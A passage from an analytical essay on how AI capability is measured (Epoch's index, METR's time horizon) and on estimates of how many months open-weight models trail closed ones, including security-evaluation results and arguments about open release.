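C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is a slope for how sharply the benchmark separates models. Ho and colleagues used average scores because results for individual questions are often unavailable. They had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible combinations. The fit can compare models that never took the same test because other models took several. If those models do well on one benchmark and badly on another, the fit assigns the second a higher difficulty.

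Epoch AI's *Methodology* illustrates the slope with two benchmarks of equal difficulty. On ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles with a slope of 0.21, a model needs to gain about 13 index points to raise its expected score from 20% to 80%. On WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks with a slope of 0.08, it needs about 35. A 10-point lead multiplies the odds of success by about 8 on ARC-AGI and about 2 on WeirdML. Unlike on CAISI's scale, a given gap on the index changes the odds by different amounts on different benchmarks. But letting the slope vary allows the index to include benchmarks that differ in how well they separate models, as most do.

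The zero and the size of the unit are arbitrary. Adding the same number to every C and D leaves the predicted scores unchanged, and so does doubling them all while halving every slope. Ho and colleagues fixed the scale by setting the difficulty of an old language benchmark to zero, which put GPT-4's capability at 1.60 and GPT-5's at 2.65. Epoch AI now sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and lists the original GPT-4 at about 126. Percentage differences therefore don't measure how much more capable GPT-5 is than GPT-4, since its number was 66% higher on the old scale and is 19% higher on the new one.

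Ho and colleagues acknowledge that one number cannot fully describe a model. Anthropic's models did better than the index predicted on SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, a benchmark that uses images, while Google's models tended to do the reverse. The index also depends on the choice of benchmarks. Splitting one benchmark into two similar halves, for example, would double the weight of its questions without changing the questions or the models.

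### METR's time horizon

METR expresses capability in hours. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the 50% time horizon, the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that a model completes half the time. Experts attempt the tasks first, to establish how long each one takes a person. The model then tries each task several times, about eight according to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, and METR fits a logistic curve to the results:

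P(success) = σ(β(log₂ h − log₂ t)).

Here t is the time a human needs for the task, h is the model's 50% horizon, and β is how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The formula closely resembles the other two, but it uses human working time instead of an estimated difficulty. METR can use it only where human time is a reasonable guide to difficulty. The main analysis in METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) leaves out benchmarks on which task length barely predicted whether models succeeded.

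METR reads other horizons from the same curve. The average β in its original tests was about 0.6. At that slope, the 80% horizon is about a fifth of the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon is about one two-hundredth of it. A model with a 50% horizon of 10 hours would have an 80% horizon of about 2 hours and a 99% horizon of about 3 minutes. Because METR calculates all of these from h and β, the 80% horizon does not independently confirm the 50% one.

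The shape of the curve therefore has a large effect on the estimated horizons. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) explains that the logistic curve is very sensitive to a model's results on very easy tasks. A few failures on those tasks make the curve shallower, which raises the 50% horizon and lowers the 80% one. For recent models, using other reasonable curves cut the 50% horizon by up to 35% and raised the 80% horizon by up to 100%. At those extremes, a 50% horizon of 10 hours would fall to 6.5 hours, and an 80% horizon of 2 hours would rise to 4. METR also found that correcting a mistake in the fitting procedure lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%.

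Data on long tasks are scarce. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) describes a set of 228 tasks, of which 31 take a person at least eight hours. METR measured human times for only five of those 31 and estimated the rest. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) states that even this enlarged set was nearly too easy for the strongest models. The estimates for leading models therefore depend on a few long tasks, on how long METR thinks people would take to do them, and on choices such as how to score cheating.

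Hours have a true zero, so a two-hour task is twice as long as a one-hour task. This makes the time horizon easier to understand than an index, but also easy to misread. METR's *Time horizon limitations* (2026) explains that the time horizon is not how long an AI system can work on its own. A model may take minutes to finish a task that takes a human eight hours, or run for days without finishing a short one. A doubled horizon also doesn't establish that a model has become twice as capable.

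### Lewis's case against the vertical axis

On a graph, the Epoch index has risen roughly in a straight line, while METR's time horizon has shot upwards. Lewis argues that the two graphs show essentially the same trend on different vertical axes, and that neither axis measures capability.

His argument begins with the logistic curve. With a slope of 1, moving from a score of 27% to 50% covers one unit, and moving from 50% to 88% covers two. Those distances depend on the curve, which researchers chose largely by convention. Ho and colleagues also tried a straight line that stops at 0% and 100%, which fitted the scores about equally well. On that line, the second distance is only 1.65 times the first. Lewis considers this a fairly minor problem because reasonable curves produce similar long-run trends.

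Lewis is more concerned that the index uses the same shape of curve for every benchmark, adjusting only for difficulty and slope. A rise from 50% to 73% counts as the same gain as a rise from 73% to 88%, whether the benchmark tests science or programming. He sees no good reason to expect this. If each benchmark could have its own shape of curve, the scores would show the order of the models but not the distances between them.

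Benchmarks also change along with the models. Designers want tests that separate the best current models, so they write new ones that are difficult in the ways that interest them at the time. If a decathlon replaced its throwing events with sprints just as a generation of great sprinters arrived, the winning totals would jump, and it would be hard to tell how much the athletes had improved. Lewis suspects something similar happened in 2024, when developers introduced models trained to reason at length and researchers produced many new tests of mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning. He found that benchmarks released from 2024 onwards had slopes about 1.5 times as steep, on average, as earlier ones, so part of the apparent acceleration that year could have come from the change in tests.

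Lewis calls this evidence far from conclusive. The newer benchmarks may really separate models more sharply, in which case the index handles them correctly. Older benchmarks may have shallow slopes only because most models in the data score near the top.

Lewis applies the same reasoning to the time horizon. When he compared METR's estimates with the percentage of tasks each model solved, he found that the horizon doubled with every gain of about 6 percentage points. Steady gains in the score therefore become exponential growth in hours. *How to game the METR plot* also suggests that the horizon may add little information beyond a benchmark score. Lewis attributes the exponential growth to the time people need, which he says rises exponentially as tasks get harder for them. He could answer a times-table question much faster than a child who hasn't memorised the table, but he would need weeks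 of textbook study to answer an exam question that a mathematics PhD student could do far sooner. If he is right, the exponential curve reflects how people handle difficult tasks as much as how AI is improving.

Taking hours as a direct measure of capability also has odd consequences. Lewis gives Claude Opus 4.5 a horizon of 293 minutes and Opus 4.6 one of 719. The gain of 426 minutes from a single update would be larger than all the progress in computing up to Opus 4.5. This makes it hard to believe that each extra hour represents an equal amount of capability. It doesn't show that METR's estimates are wrong, because any quantity that keeps doubling produces comparisons like this.

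### Agreement between the measures

Defenders of these scales can point out that the scales agree with each other. Ho and colleagues fitted a straight line relating the index to the logarithm of the METR time horizon, using about 60% of the models that had one, then tested it on the rest. The index accounted for 85% of the variation among those models (R² = 0.85), compared with a median of 62% for the 18 individual benchmarks with enough data. Combining benchmarks evidently captures something that most single benchmarks miss and that helps models complete METR's tasks.

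This is good evidence that the two scales rank models in much the same way, but weaker evidence about the distances between models, because both methods rely on logistic curves and draw heavily on technical tasks. It also can't settle whether capability is growing steadily or exponentially. Epoch AI's *FAQ* reports that, when the index was launched, 5 points corresponded to roughly one doubling of the time horizon. Decibels and sound power are related in a similar way. Adding 10 decibels multiplies the power by ten, so a sound that gains 10 decibels a minute is growing steadily in decibels and exponentially in power. A commenter on Lewis's essay, *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, likewise thinks the index and the time horizon express one thing in different units.

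The FAQ also makes the stronger claim that a 10-point gain should in theory be equally "impressive" anywhere on the scale. An early result casts doubt on this. Ho and colleagues, quoted by Lewis, estimate that GPT-5 may have improved on GPT-4 by twice as much as GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3, although many people found the newer model's advance less impressive. Ho and colleagues suggest that the many releases between GPT-4 and GPT-5 made the change feel smaller, or that sparse data made the estimates for older models unreliable. Either could be true, but without an independent way to measure the jumps, nobody can tell whether the index or the popular impression is more accurate.

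Another commenter replies that even temperature was hard to measure, since two kinds of thermometer may agree only at the points where someone has calibrated them to agree. Lewis accepts the comparison and thinks AI researchers might get a reliable scale as physicists eventually did, by improving their instruments and theories together. But physicists had fixed points, such as the freezing and boiling points of water, and AI researchers have few equivalents.

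### What successful predictions can establish

A scale that predicts results people care about can be useful even if it is not a true measure of capability. Ho and colleagues found that, on benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the index accounted for an average of 81% of the variation in scores. Those scores had helped to set the index, so this was not a forecast. When they extended the trend from before September 2024, it slightly underestimated the following year's progress, probably because it did not account for the spread of reasoning models.

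Good predictions can't show that the scale's intervals are correct. Suppose we replaced each model's capability C with K = e^C and rewrote the formula as score = σ(α(ln K − D)). Every predicted score would stay the same, but the best models' capability, which Ho and colleagues found rising by 0.55 units a year, would grow by 73% a year. The same data and equally accurate predictions would support calling progress either steady or exponential.

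A smooth change of scale can bend a straight line gradually, but it cannot produce a sudden change of speed. Ho and colleagues found that in April 2024 the rate of improvement rose from 0.352 to 0.689 units a year, a factor of 1.95. They compare this with METR's finding that the doubling time of the horizon may have fallen from seven months to four, a speed-up of 1.75 times. If the rate of improvement did not really jump, something about the tests must have changed at about the same time, as Lewis proposes. The bend in METR's trend may come from its mix of tasks, since the shortest come from one collection and most of the longer ones from another, and the trend bends near the point where models have mastered the short tasks.

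Longer tasks could widen the gaps between models' scores because small differences in accuracy compound over many steps. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time will complete 50 steps in a row about 61% of the time, compared with about 36% for a model that is right 98% of the time. This explanation is plausible, but Lewis has not shown that it accounts for the whole acceleration. He did not refit the index using only earlier or only later benchmarks, partly because removing so much data could hide a real change.

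Ho and colleagues' own checks also give reason for caution. Their method detected an acceleration 38% of the time, on average, in simulated histories that contained none. The increase they found in the real data was also just short of their threshold of a doubling. An acceleration in 2024 seems more likely than not, because a new kind of model appeared at about that time, but its size is very uncertain.

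Lewis thinks economic measures may be the least bad alternative, because they concern things people already value. They don't always rise with test scores. By his account, METR's studies of software developers found effects on productivity ranging from a 20% loss to a 20% gain, over a period when the time horizon rose from about one hour to five. Revenue is easy to count, but a commenter notes that if Anthropic's recent growth continued, the company would earn as much as the rest of the world economy in about three years. For particular questions, such as whether AI is a major threat to computer security, Lewis suggests looking at specific evidence like incidents, insurance premiums and security test results.

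CAISI's 460 points can be read as a prediction of the odds of success on tasks like the ones it used, but not as an amount of general capability. Comparing models by date avoids some of the difficulty, because to work out how many months one model trails another, you in principle need to know only when an earlier model first reached the same level.

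## How far open models are behind closed ones

Comparing models by date avoids the problem of units, but it hasn't produced agreement. Recent estimates put open-weight models two to ten months behind closed ones. They all measure the lag between the first closed model to reach a given level and the first open-weight model to reach it, but they differ in the tests used, the models compared and how the time is counted.

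Epoch AI, CAISI and AISI have each published estimates of how far open models trail closed ones, as have others. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026), a study by the research company SemiAnalysis, measured how long open models took to catch up with particular closed ones. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured the lag in days on an index from Artificial Analysis.

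| Source | Date | Models compared | Measure | Estimated lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | November 2024 | Best open and best closed | Methods that predate its index | About a year |
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | Best open and best closed, January 2023 to October 2025 | Epoch index | 3 months (3.5 before rounding); 7 points |
| CAISI | May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro and leading US models | Nine benchmarks in five domains | 8 months |
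| Epoch AI | May 2026 | Best open and best closed, January to May 2026 | Epoch index | 4 months; 8 points |
| An analysis of 17 benchmarks | 2026 | First open and first closed model to pass each score | Private tests; public tests | 8–10 months; 4–6 months |
| CAISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and leading US models | Overall scale; security scale | About 6 months; about 4 months |
| AISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4 Pro and leading closed models | Computer-security tests | 4–7 months |
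| Cloutier and colleagues | August 2026 | Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, and the open models that passed them | Four benchmarks for agents | 4.8 months; 6 months |
| Raschka | December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro and the best closed models | Artificial Analysis Progress Index | 64 days at release; 93 days on 3 December |

CAISI matched GLM-5.2 with GPT-5.2 overall and with Claude Opus 4.6 in security. The six-month lag overall and the four-month lag in security are based on those two models' release dates.

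### Counting the days

Raschka's calculation is the easiest to follow. He counts the days from when a publicly available closed model first matched or beat an open model's score to when the open model's weights were released. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 337. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level on 1 September 2026, and Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, so the lag was 64 days. By 3 December the lag had grown to 93 days because no open model had done better.

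The lag could also be measured to an earlier date. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) reports that Moonshot unveiled the model on 23 October and promised the weights for 4 November. Counting to the announcement gives a lag of 52 days, but the November date is the right one for anyone who wants to run or alter the model without Moonshot's involvement.

If the lag grows every day until the next leading open model is released, the daily average is longer than the lag on release day. When a new model comes out every T days and is L days behind on arrival, the average is L + T/2 days. For example, models that arrive 100 days behind and come out every 60 days have an average lag of 130 days. Epoch AI's May 2026 estimate is a daily average covering 1 January to 28 May, whereas AISI compares models by their release dates. Other things being equal, Epoch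 AI's method should therefore give the longer lag.

### What counts as catching up

An open model often scores between two closed ones. Suppose the best closed model scored 50 in January, a new one scored 60 in June, and an open model scores 55 in October. The open model has beaten a nine-month-old model and fallen short of a four-month-old one. Raschka's rule puts the lag at four months, because the open model would have been the best available until June. Someone who reports only which closed model it has overtaken will put the lag at nine months.

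This difference may explain two conflicting accounts of DeepSeek's R1, the model that alarmed investors in January 2025. Raschka puts R1 130 days behind, counting from OpenAI's release of o1-preview, its first model trained to reason at length. Cloutier and colleagues found that R1 was still 12.1 points short on their benchmarks and that open models closed the gap only with an updated R1 in May 2025, after 8.5 months. Besides using different tests, the two measured the lag differently. Under Raschka's rule, R1 could score below o1-preview and still be 130 days behind, while Cloutier and colleagues kept counting until an open model caught up.

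Testers also have to allow for error in the scores. Kimi K2.6, an earlier Moonshot model, scored 151.6 on Epoch AI's index. Closed models had passed that level by 18 November 2025, when Google released Gemini 3 Pro, which scored 153.5. If any higher score counts as a lead, Kimi K2.6 was at least 153 days behind when it came out on 20 April 2026, and at least 191 days behind by 28 May.

Epoch AI's average lag of four months comes from a lenient rule for deciding when an open model has caught up with a closed one. Epoch AI redraws the benchmark scores at random many times, refits the index each time, and counts the open model as having plausibly caught up if it beats the closed one in at least 5% of these trials. If the open model must instead have the higher estimated score, the average lag rises to six months.

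Under the lenient rule, less certain scores make it easier for an open model to win 5% of the trials, so poor data tend to make the lag look shorter. The four-month figure is how recent a closed model has to be for us to be confident that open models haven't matched it. Six months is the better figure for the more usual question of when open models probably reached a given level.

Epoch AI's earlier estimate also allowed for error. In its October 2025 table, Meta's Llama 3.1-405B scored 128.05 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then the best closed model, scored 130. Epoch AI counted them as level, which put the gap at zero. Raschka puts the same Llama model 71 days behind. Epoch AI's scores would give the same figure without the allowance for error, because GPT-4o had reached 128.42 on 13 May 2024.

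The rise from three months to four between Epoch AI's two estimates is weak evidence that open models have fallen further behind. The October estimate averaged the lag over levels of the index and covered almost three years, while the later one averaged it over days and covered five months. Individual lags in the October data ranged from zero to 14 months, the time an open model took to catch up with GPT-4. The 90% confidence interval for the October average was 1.1 to 5.3 months, which easily includes four.

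### Looking back and looking forward

Most of these estimates measure how long ago closed models reached the level of a given open model. People making plans usually want to know how long open models will take to match today's best closed model, which nobody can measure until it happens.

Cloutier and colleagues come closest to measuring the lag, by timing how long open models take to pass a closed model after its release. They divide the history of language models into eras and use different benchmarks for each, because developers stop caring about old tests once their models master them. In the current era of agents, the open model Kimi K2.6 passed Claude Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months, and GLM-5.2, also open, passed GPT-5.2 after six months. They conclude that the time open models need to catch up with the first closed model of an era has halved with each new era.

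The evidence for a halving of the gap is weak. The gap was 8.5 months in the previous era, so a fall to 4.8 months is a 44% reduction, and a fall to six months is 29%. There have been only three eras, and the result depends on which closed model starts each one. Cloutier and colleagues start the current era with Opus 4.5 because users found it reliable, although GPT-5.2, released 17 days later, did better on their benchmarks.

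Estimates of how long open models will take to catch up are also biased if they average only the cases where open models have already done so. Such an average leaves out the closed models that open ones have not yet matched, and those may take the longest. This could matter a good deal in computer security. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* combines about fifteen security benchmarks and places Claude Mythos Preview, released in April 2026, around seven months ahead of the trend. If open models continued to follow that trend five months behind, they would need about twelve months to match it.

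A backward-looking lag measures the age of the closed models that today's open models can match, so it does not change at first when a closed model makes a sudden jump. It grows later, and only if open developers take unusually long to cover the range of capability that the closed model skipped. AISI warns that its lag figure of four to seven months does not predict whether open models will reproduce the recent jumps by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

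### Models that nobody outside has seen

Public release dates are easy to check, but they do not show when a developer first had a capability. Cloutier and colleagues report that OpenAI finished training GPT-4 218 days before releasing it. They also estimate that Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public 114 days after it finished training Mythos, assuming that training ended in mid-February 2026. Raschka and Epoch AI caution that closed developers may have better models than the ones they sell.

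Open developers hold finished models for a while too, so the correction has to include both delays. If the lag between public releases is L, the closed developer waits c days after training and the open developer waits o days, the lag between finished models is

L + c − o.

If an open model is released 120 days after a comparable closed one, and the closed model was held back for 114 days before release and the open one for 30, the developers are 204 days apart. Outsiders rarely know either delay. Cloutier and colleagues consider the objection that closed companies spend longer on safety testing, which would make recent catch-up times look too short. They reply that such delays are nothing new, and that GPT-4's was longer than the one they estimate for Mythos. This is a fair defence of the trend, but in any single year the gap between developers could still be months longer than the gap between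 releases.

### Months and points

The same lag in months can mean a large or small difference in capability, depending on how fast closed models were improving. In *On Kimi K3*, about Moonshot's July 2026 model, the blogger thezvi writes that the lag has shrunk but "the months are denser now."

Epoch AI's two figures for 2026 illustrate the problem. It puts the gap at eight points, which it compares to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, released eight and a half months apart, but it puts the lag at only four months. The figures are compatible because Epoch AI applies its 5% rule to the months but not to the points. Readers who treat the two figures as the same gap in different units will think closed models are improving about twice as fast as they did between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

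The point gap between two models can also change when the index is updated. In October 2025, the index put GPT-5 about six points above o3, an earlier OpenAI model. By May 2026, with more benchmarks and refitted scores, the same gap was under three points. Refitting an index doesn't change release dates, though it can change which models count as equal.

Kimi K3.1 Pro shows how different the gap can look on different scales. Franzen reported in October that it had overtaken GPT-6 Astra on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. By December it trailed the top closed models on that index by about 11 to 12 points, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026). On the company's Progress Index, it was 31 points behind Claude Fable 5.2. Raschka used the Progress Index because the tests behind the Intelligence Index change between versions.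 Some of the change since October may therefore come from the tests and some from new closed models.

### DeepSeek V4 Pro on four sets of tests

DeepSeek released V4 Pro on 24 April 2026, and its estimated lag depends heavily on who tested it and how.

| Tests | Closed models with similar results | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks in DeepSeek's own report, as CAISI reads them | Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 | About 2 months |
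| AISI's short security tasks | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| CAISI's nine benchmarks | GPT-5 | About 8 months |
| AISI's simulated company network | None named; below Claude Sonnet 4.5 | More than 7 months |

The estimates of two months and eight months differ because they use different benchmarks. Even on CAISI's tests, V4 Pro roughly matches Opus 4.6 in science and mathematics, but it falls well behind on abstract puzzles, translating programs between languages and security challenges. CAISI points out that DeepSeek's report included none of these three tests. The estimate of about eight months therefore depends mainly on how much weight one gives those abilities.

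AISI's five-month estimate is harder to explain by subject. Security was one of V4 Pro's worst subjects in CAISI's evaluation, so we might expect a lag based only on security to be longer than eight months. But closed models had been improving quickly at security, so a large difference in scores can correspond to a short time. The tasks also differed in difficulty. CAISI used 285 difficult challenges, whereas 43 of AISI's 70 tasks were at the level of an apprentice or someone with no security expertise. Including easy tasks that all the models pass makes the models look closer in ability than they are.

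The rule for matching models may have mattered too. In *Import AI 465*, Clark (2026) reads AISI's results as placing V4 Pro between Opus 4.5 and GPT-5. The gap is five months if counted from Opus 4.5 and eight and a half if counted from GPT-5. The token budget is a less likely cause, since AISI's comparison models stayed the same when it used its full set of 96 tasks with a limit of 50 million tokens per task instead of 2.5 million per attempt.

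On the simulated network, a model has to chain 32 steps into a complete attack. V4 Pro got less far than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and behind the security frontier at the time. V4 Pro must therefore lag by more than seven months on this test, which is outside AISI's headline range of four to seven. The upper end of that range comes from GLM-5.2, which got as far as Opus 4.5, a model just under seven months older.

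AISI regards the network results as weaker evidence because it has far fewer networks than short tasks. It also can't tell whether a model that gets stuck lacks a particular hacking skill or can't sustain a long plan. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, which sells closed models, suspects that open models "lack a bit of the generalization magic juice" of closed ones. That would explain why they do worse on long attacks, but AISI's tests can't confirm it.

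### The dispute over CAISI's tests

CAISI has two main defences of its eight-month figure. It chose its benchmarks before it saw the results, so it could not have picked them because V4 Pro did badly on them. Two of the nine benchmarks were also held out from developers: ARC-AGI-2's semi-private puzzles and PortBench, CAISI's test of translating programs. V4 Pro could not have gained much on these from training on the questions.

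Outsiders cannot check whether PortBench is fair or happens to suit American models. Choosing the tests in advance does not prevent bias either, because an agency could commit to a list that favours one side. Either finding, that China is well behind or that it is catching up, is politically useful to the US government.

CAISI has a good reason to keep the questions private, and much of the evidence against the developers' claims is public. The security challenges V4 Pro did badly on come from a public benchmark, though CAISI estimated part of V4 Pro's score. Anyone with access to the models could run the remaining challenges. The ARC Prize Foundation, which wrote the abstract puzzles, can test models on them without CAISI.

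Z.ai placed its model GLM-5.2 between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 in coding, which would put it no more than two months behind. On PortBench, a private test, CAISI gave GLM-5.2 41.7%, against 60.7% for Opus 4.8. GLM-5.2 also trailed on SWE-bench Verified, whose questions are public, scoring 75.3% to Opus 4.8's 87.1%. Even someone who distrusts the private test entirely would therefore have reason to doubt Z.ai's claim, although the flaws in SWE-bench Verified make the size of the gap on that test uncertain.

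Other testers have reached similar results for GLM-5.2 without using PortBench. Cloutier and colleagues, who ran most of their tests themselves, found that the model passed GPT-5.2 after six months, the same lag that CAISI's overall comparison implies. In security, CAISI and AISI both found it comparable to Opus 4.6, although the two institutes work together and are not fully independent. This agreement makes it less likely that CAISI's methods are badly biased, but it doesn't confirm the eight-month estimate for V4 Pro. That estimate rests largely on three of the nine benchmarks, and outsiders can inspect the questions in only one of those three.

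Some reports have also read more into the evaluation than CAISI's text supports. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* describes Chinese models as falling further behind, but CAISI writes that the American frontier tends to lead the Chinese one by roughly eight months, which describes a steady lead in time.

### Private and public benchmarks

An analysis of 17 benchmarks gives the best evidence on whether private tests change the estimated lag. The analysts chose a series of threshold scores on each benchmark, usually five percentage points apart. For each threshold, they measured the time between the first closed model passing it and the first open model doing so. From about 110 such measurements, they estimated that the recent lag was 8–10 months on the eight private benchmarks and 4–6 months on the nine public ones.

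If open developers train on public test questions, or on tasks closely modelled on them, their models will catch up with closed ones sooner on public tests than on private ones. The analysts suspect that something like this is happening, and Epoch AI also thinks its index may understate the gap because open models tend to do worse on private tests. Clark noticed that Kimi K3 was brittle and thought this might come from tuning it to benchmarks.

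Contamination is not the only possible explanation. The private and public benchmarks also test different things. All three benchmarks that the analysts classed as reasoning are private, and open models may be worse at that kind of task. Testers with private questions often run open models through outside hosts, which can lower the models' scores. Some of the private benchmarks may also favour closed models. OpenAI had access to FrontierMath questions, and testing closed models on ARC's puzzles exposes the puzzles to the companies that run the models.

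The measurements also have weaknesses. The first model to pass a score may have been lucky, and benchmarks usually include more closed models than open ones, so closed developers get more chances at an early lucky result. Many benchmarks were missing important models. Claude Opus 4.7, itself a closed model, made the initial judgements about whether each measurement was still usable, and the analysts overruled some of them. Developers themselves reported many of the public scores for older models.

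These problems make the exact difference uncertain, but its direction is believable. It fits both the drop in scores that researchers found when they wrote new versions of public questions and V4 Pro's results on CAISI's tests. Estimates based only on public benchmarks probably understate how far open models lag on new tasks. It is unclear by how much, and it would be unwise to double the estimated lag based on this analysis.

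### Kimi K3 and the newest evidence

Moonshot announced Kimi K3 in July 2026. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint evaluation by the British and American institutes, found its security skills clearly better than those of GLM-5.2 and clearly worse than those of the strongest American models. On ExploitBench, Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, the strongest closed models achieved the most serious kind of exploit, which lets an attacker run any code on the target, on an average of 20 of the 41 tasks, while Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2 achieved it on none.

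On the simulated company network, Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the attack's 32 steps, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. Kimi K3 also completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts, which only closed models had done before. Four publicly released closed models had completed it, and the two most reliable did so in six and seven of ten attempts. Kimi K3 has therefore caught up with those models in being able to finish the attack at all, but it is still far behind in how reliably it does so.

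The institutes did not convert these results into a lag in months, and the evidence would hardly support one. They estimated Kimi K3's overall security capability from ExploitBench alone, so the margin of error is wider than for the other models. The way Moonshot hosted the model limited which tests they could run, and they call the assessment preliminary.

Estimates differ on how far Kimi K3 lags behind closed models overall. Raschka's index puts it 95 days behind. Before the weights came out, thezvi put it at least four months behind and guessed six, reasoning that it probably does better on benchmarks than in practical use. Cloutier and colleagues found that Kimi K3 could outscore Claude Fable 5 on their benchmarks, but they still preferred Fable for their daily work. They attribute this partly to Anthropic's better software around the model, so their preference may be weak evidence about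 the model itself.

### Which estimates disagree

CAISI's estimate of eight months and Epoch AI's estimate of four measure different gaps. CAISI compared one Chinese model, V4 Pro, with the American frontier. Epoch AI averaged over the best open models from any country on each day, and its table had no index score for V4 Pro. Requiring open models to have the higher score raises Epoch AI's figure to six months. The remaining two months could easily come from CAISI's use of private tests and its heavier emphasis on abstract puzzles and security.

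The measured gap between open and closed models can also depend on which country's open models are counted. On 3 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind the closed frontier, while Amazon Ergo, the best American open-weight model on the same index, was 177 days behind. A claim about "open models" based on Kimi is therefore mainly about Chinese developers.

The disagreement between DeepSeek's and CAISI's benchmarks over V4 Pro is more substantial, because people use both to judge how good the model is overall. CAISI's figure deserves more weight because it fixed its list of benchmarks in advance and included held-out tests. Two months is a fair estimate of the gap for someone who needs help with science questions or competition mathematics.

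The sources also disagree about whether the gap is closing. AISI found that the security lag fell from 6–10 months for open models released between January and September 2025 to 4–7 months in 2026, and Cloutier and colleagues think catch-up times are shrinking. CAISI's estimate of the overall lag fell from about eight months for V4 Pro to about six for GLM-5.2, but CAISI had dropped the abstract puzzles on which V4 Pro did badly, so the change of tests may explain some of that fall. Epoch AI found a slightly longer lag in 2026 than in earlier years, and the analysis of 17 benchmarks showed that the gap had grown since January 2025.

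In that analysis, the gap was smallest around January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, so almost any later period will look worse by comparison. AISI's baseline covers most of 2025, when its security tests showed a much longer lag, so 2026 looks better. Both trends can be correct, but neither is a good basis for predicting the lag in 2027.

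## What arguments about open release assume about capability

Four arguments are common in debates about whether developers should publish the weights of capable models. One is that the lag gives people time to prepare for what open models will be able to do, and a forecast of the lag would be most useful to those who hold this view. The others are that a release matters only for the risk it adds beyond that of existing tools, that some capabilities are too dangerous to release in weights nobody can take back, and that open weights make independent testing, defence and competition possible.

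All four arguments depend on claims about capability, but the word doesn't mean the same thing in all of them. They differ on whether to measure a model against the frontier or a fixed standard, whether its general ability or its skill at one harmful task matters, and whether to test the version its developer offers or one that someone has altered.

### The lag as time to prepare

If a closed model is the first to acquire a dangerous skill, its developer can warn the people at risk and let them use the model to find their own weaknesses. If they repair these before an open model acquires the same skill, releasing the open model will do much less harm. Anthropic followed this plan in April 2026, when it limited Claude Mythos Preview to trusted defenders in a programme called Project Glasswing. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026),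 Anthropic's account of what followed, reports that the defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. The further open models lag behind closed ones, the more this reasoning favours open release over caution.

The plan fails if an open model reaches the same capability first. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), Z.ai reported that its GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known security flaws, ahead of Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. These are the developer's figures, and GLM-5.3 trailed both models on ExploitBench, which tests building working attacks. Its predecessor, GLM-5.2, showed a similar split. SecureWorld's *Alert* describes it as roughly level with Mythos at detecting vulnerabilities, but CAISI found that Mythos Preview scored more than twice as high on ExploitBench. An open model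 may therefore have a long lag in exploiting flaws even if it has none in finding them.

The interval must also be long enough. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports that in Anthropic's tests on ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 built complete exploits in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview. A difference of six could easily be luck. Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights in August, within five months of Anthropic's announcement of Mythos Preview, though Epoch AI's trend for security benchmarks had implied a wait of about twelve months. This is only one benchmark, but it suggests that planning around an average lag is risky.

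Defenders also have to be able to use the time. Once a vulnerability is found, someone must write a repair and everyone who uses the software must install it. Some repairs, such as replacing encryption, take far longer than others. On 2 December 2026, the US National Security Agency (NSA) warned that discoveries by AI companies threatened existing systems, and urged an immediate move to post-quantum cryptography, a newer kind of encryption designed to resist quantum computers. The Times of Israel's *‘Do not underestimate’* reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Cloudflare and other large companies then called on organisations to switch as soon as possible, and Cloudflare's chief executive repeated the warning on 3 December.

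Anthropic (2026) said two days later, in a joint statement with OpenAI, that researchers at each company had found weaknesses in some widely used cryptography while testing unreleased models. The companies withheld their methods to give defenders time to act. The statement is relevant here only as an example of how long preparation can take, since it doesn't mention open weights and isn't evidence that an open model could find the same weaknesses. Both companies had expected to move their own systems several years from now, and they now aim to finish in the first half of 2027. Even this faster schedule could take almost seven months, the upper end of AISI's estimate of the security lag, and most organisations have fewer engineers.

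Anyone relying on this argument needs to know when an open model will reach a fixed level of skill at a particular kind of attack, after users have removed its safeguards. A general index that ranks models against the frontier can help estimate that date, but it can be badly wrong for any one skill.

### The risk a release adds

The second argument is that a release should be judged by its marginal risk, the risk it adds to what other available tools already make possible. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, developed it into a method for assessing misuse. The 25 authors included academics and staff from Meta, Mozilla, Hugging Face and the Open Source Initiative. They recommend six steps for each kind of misuse:

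1. Identify the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources.
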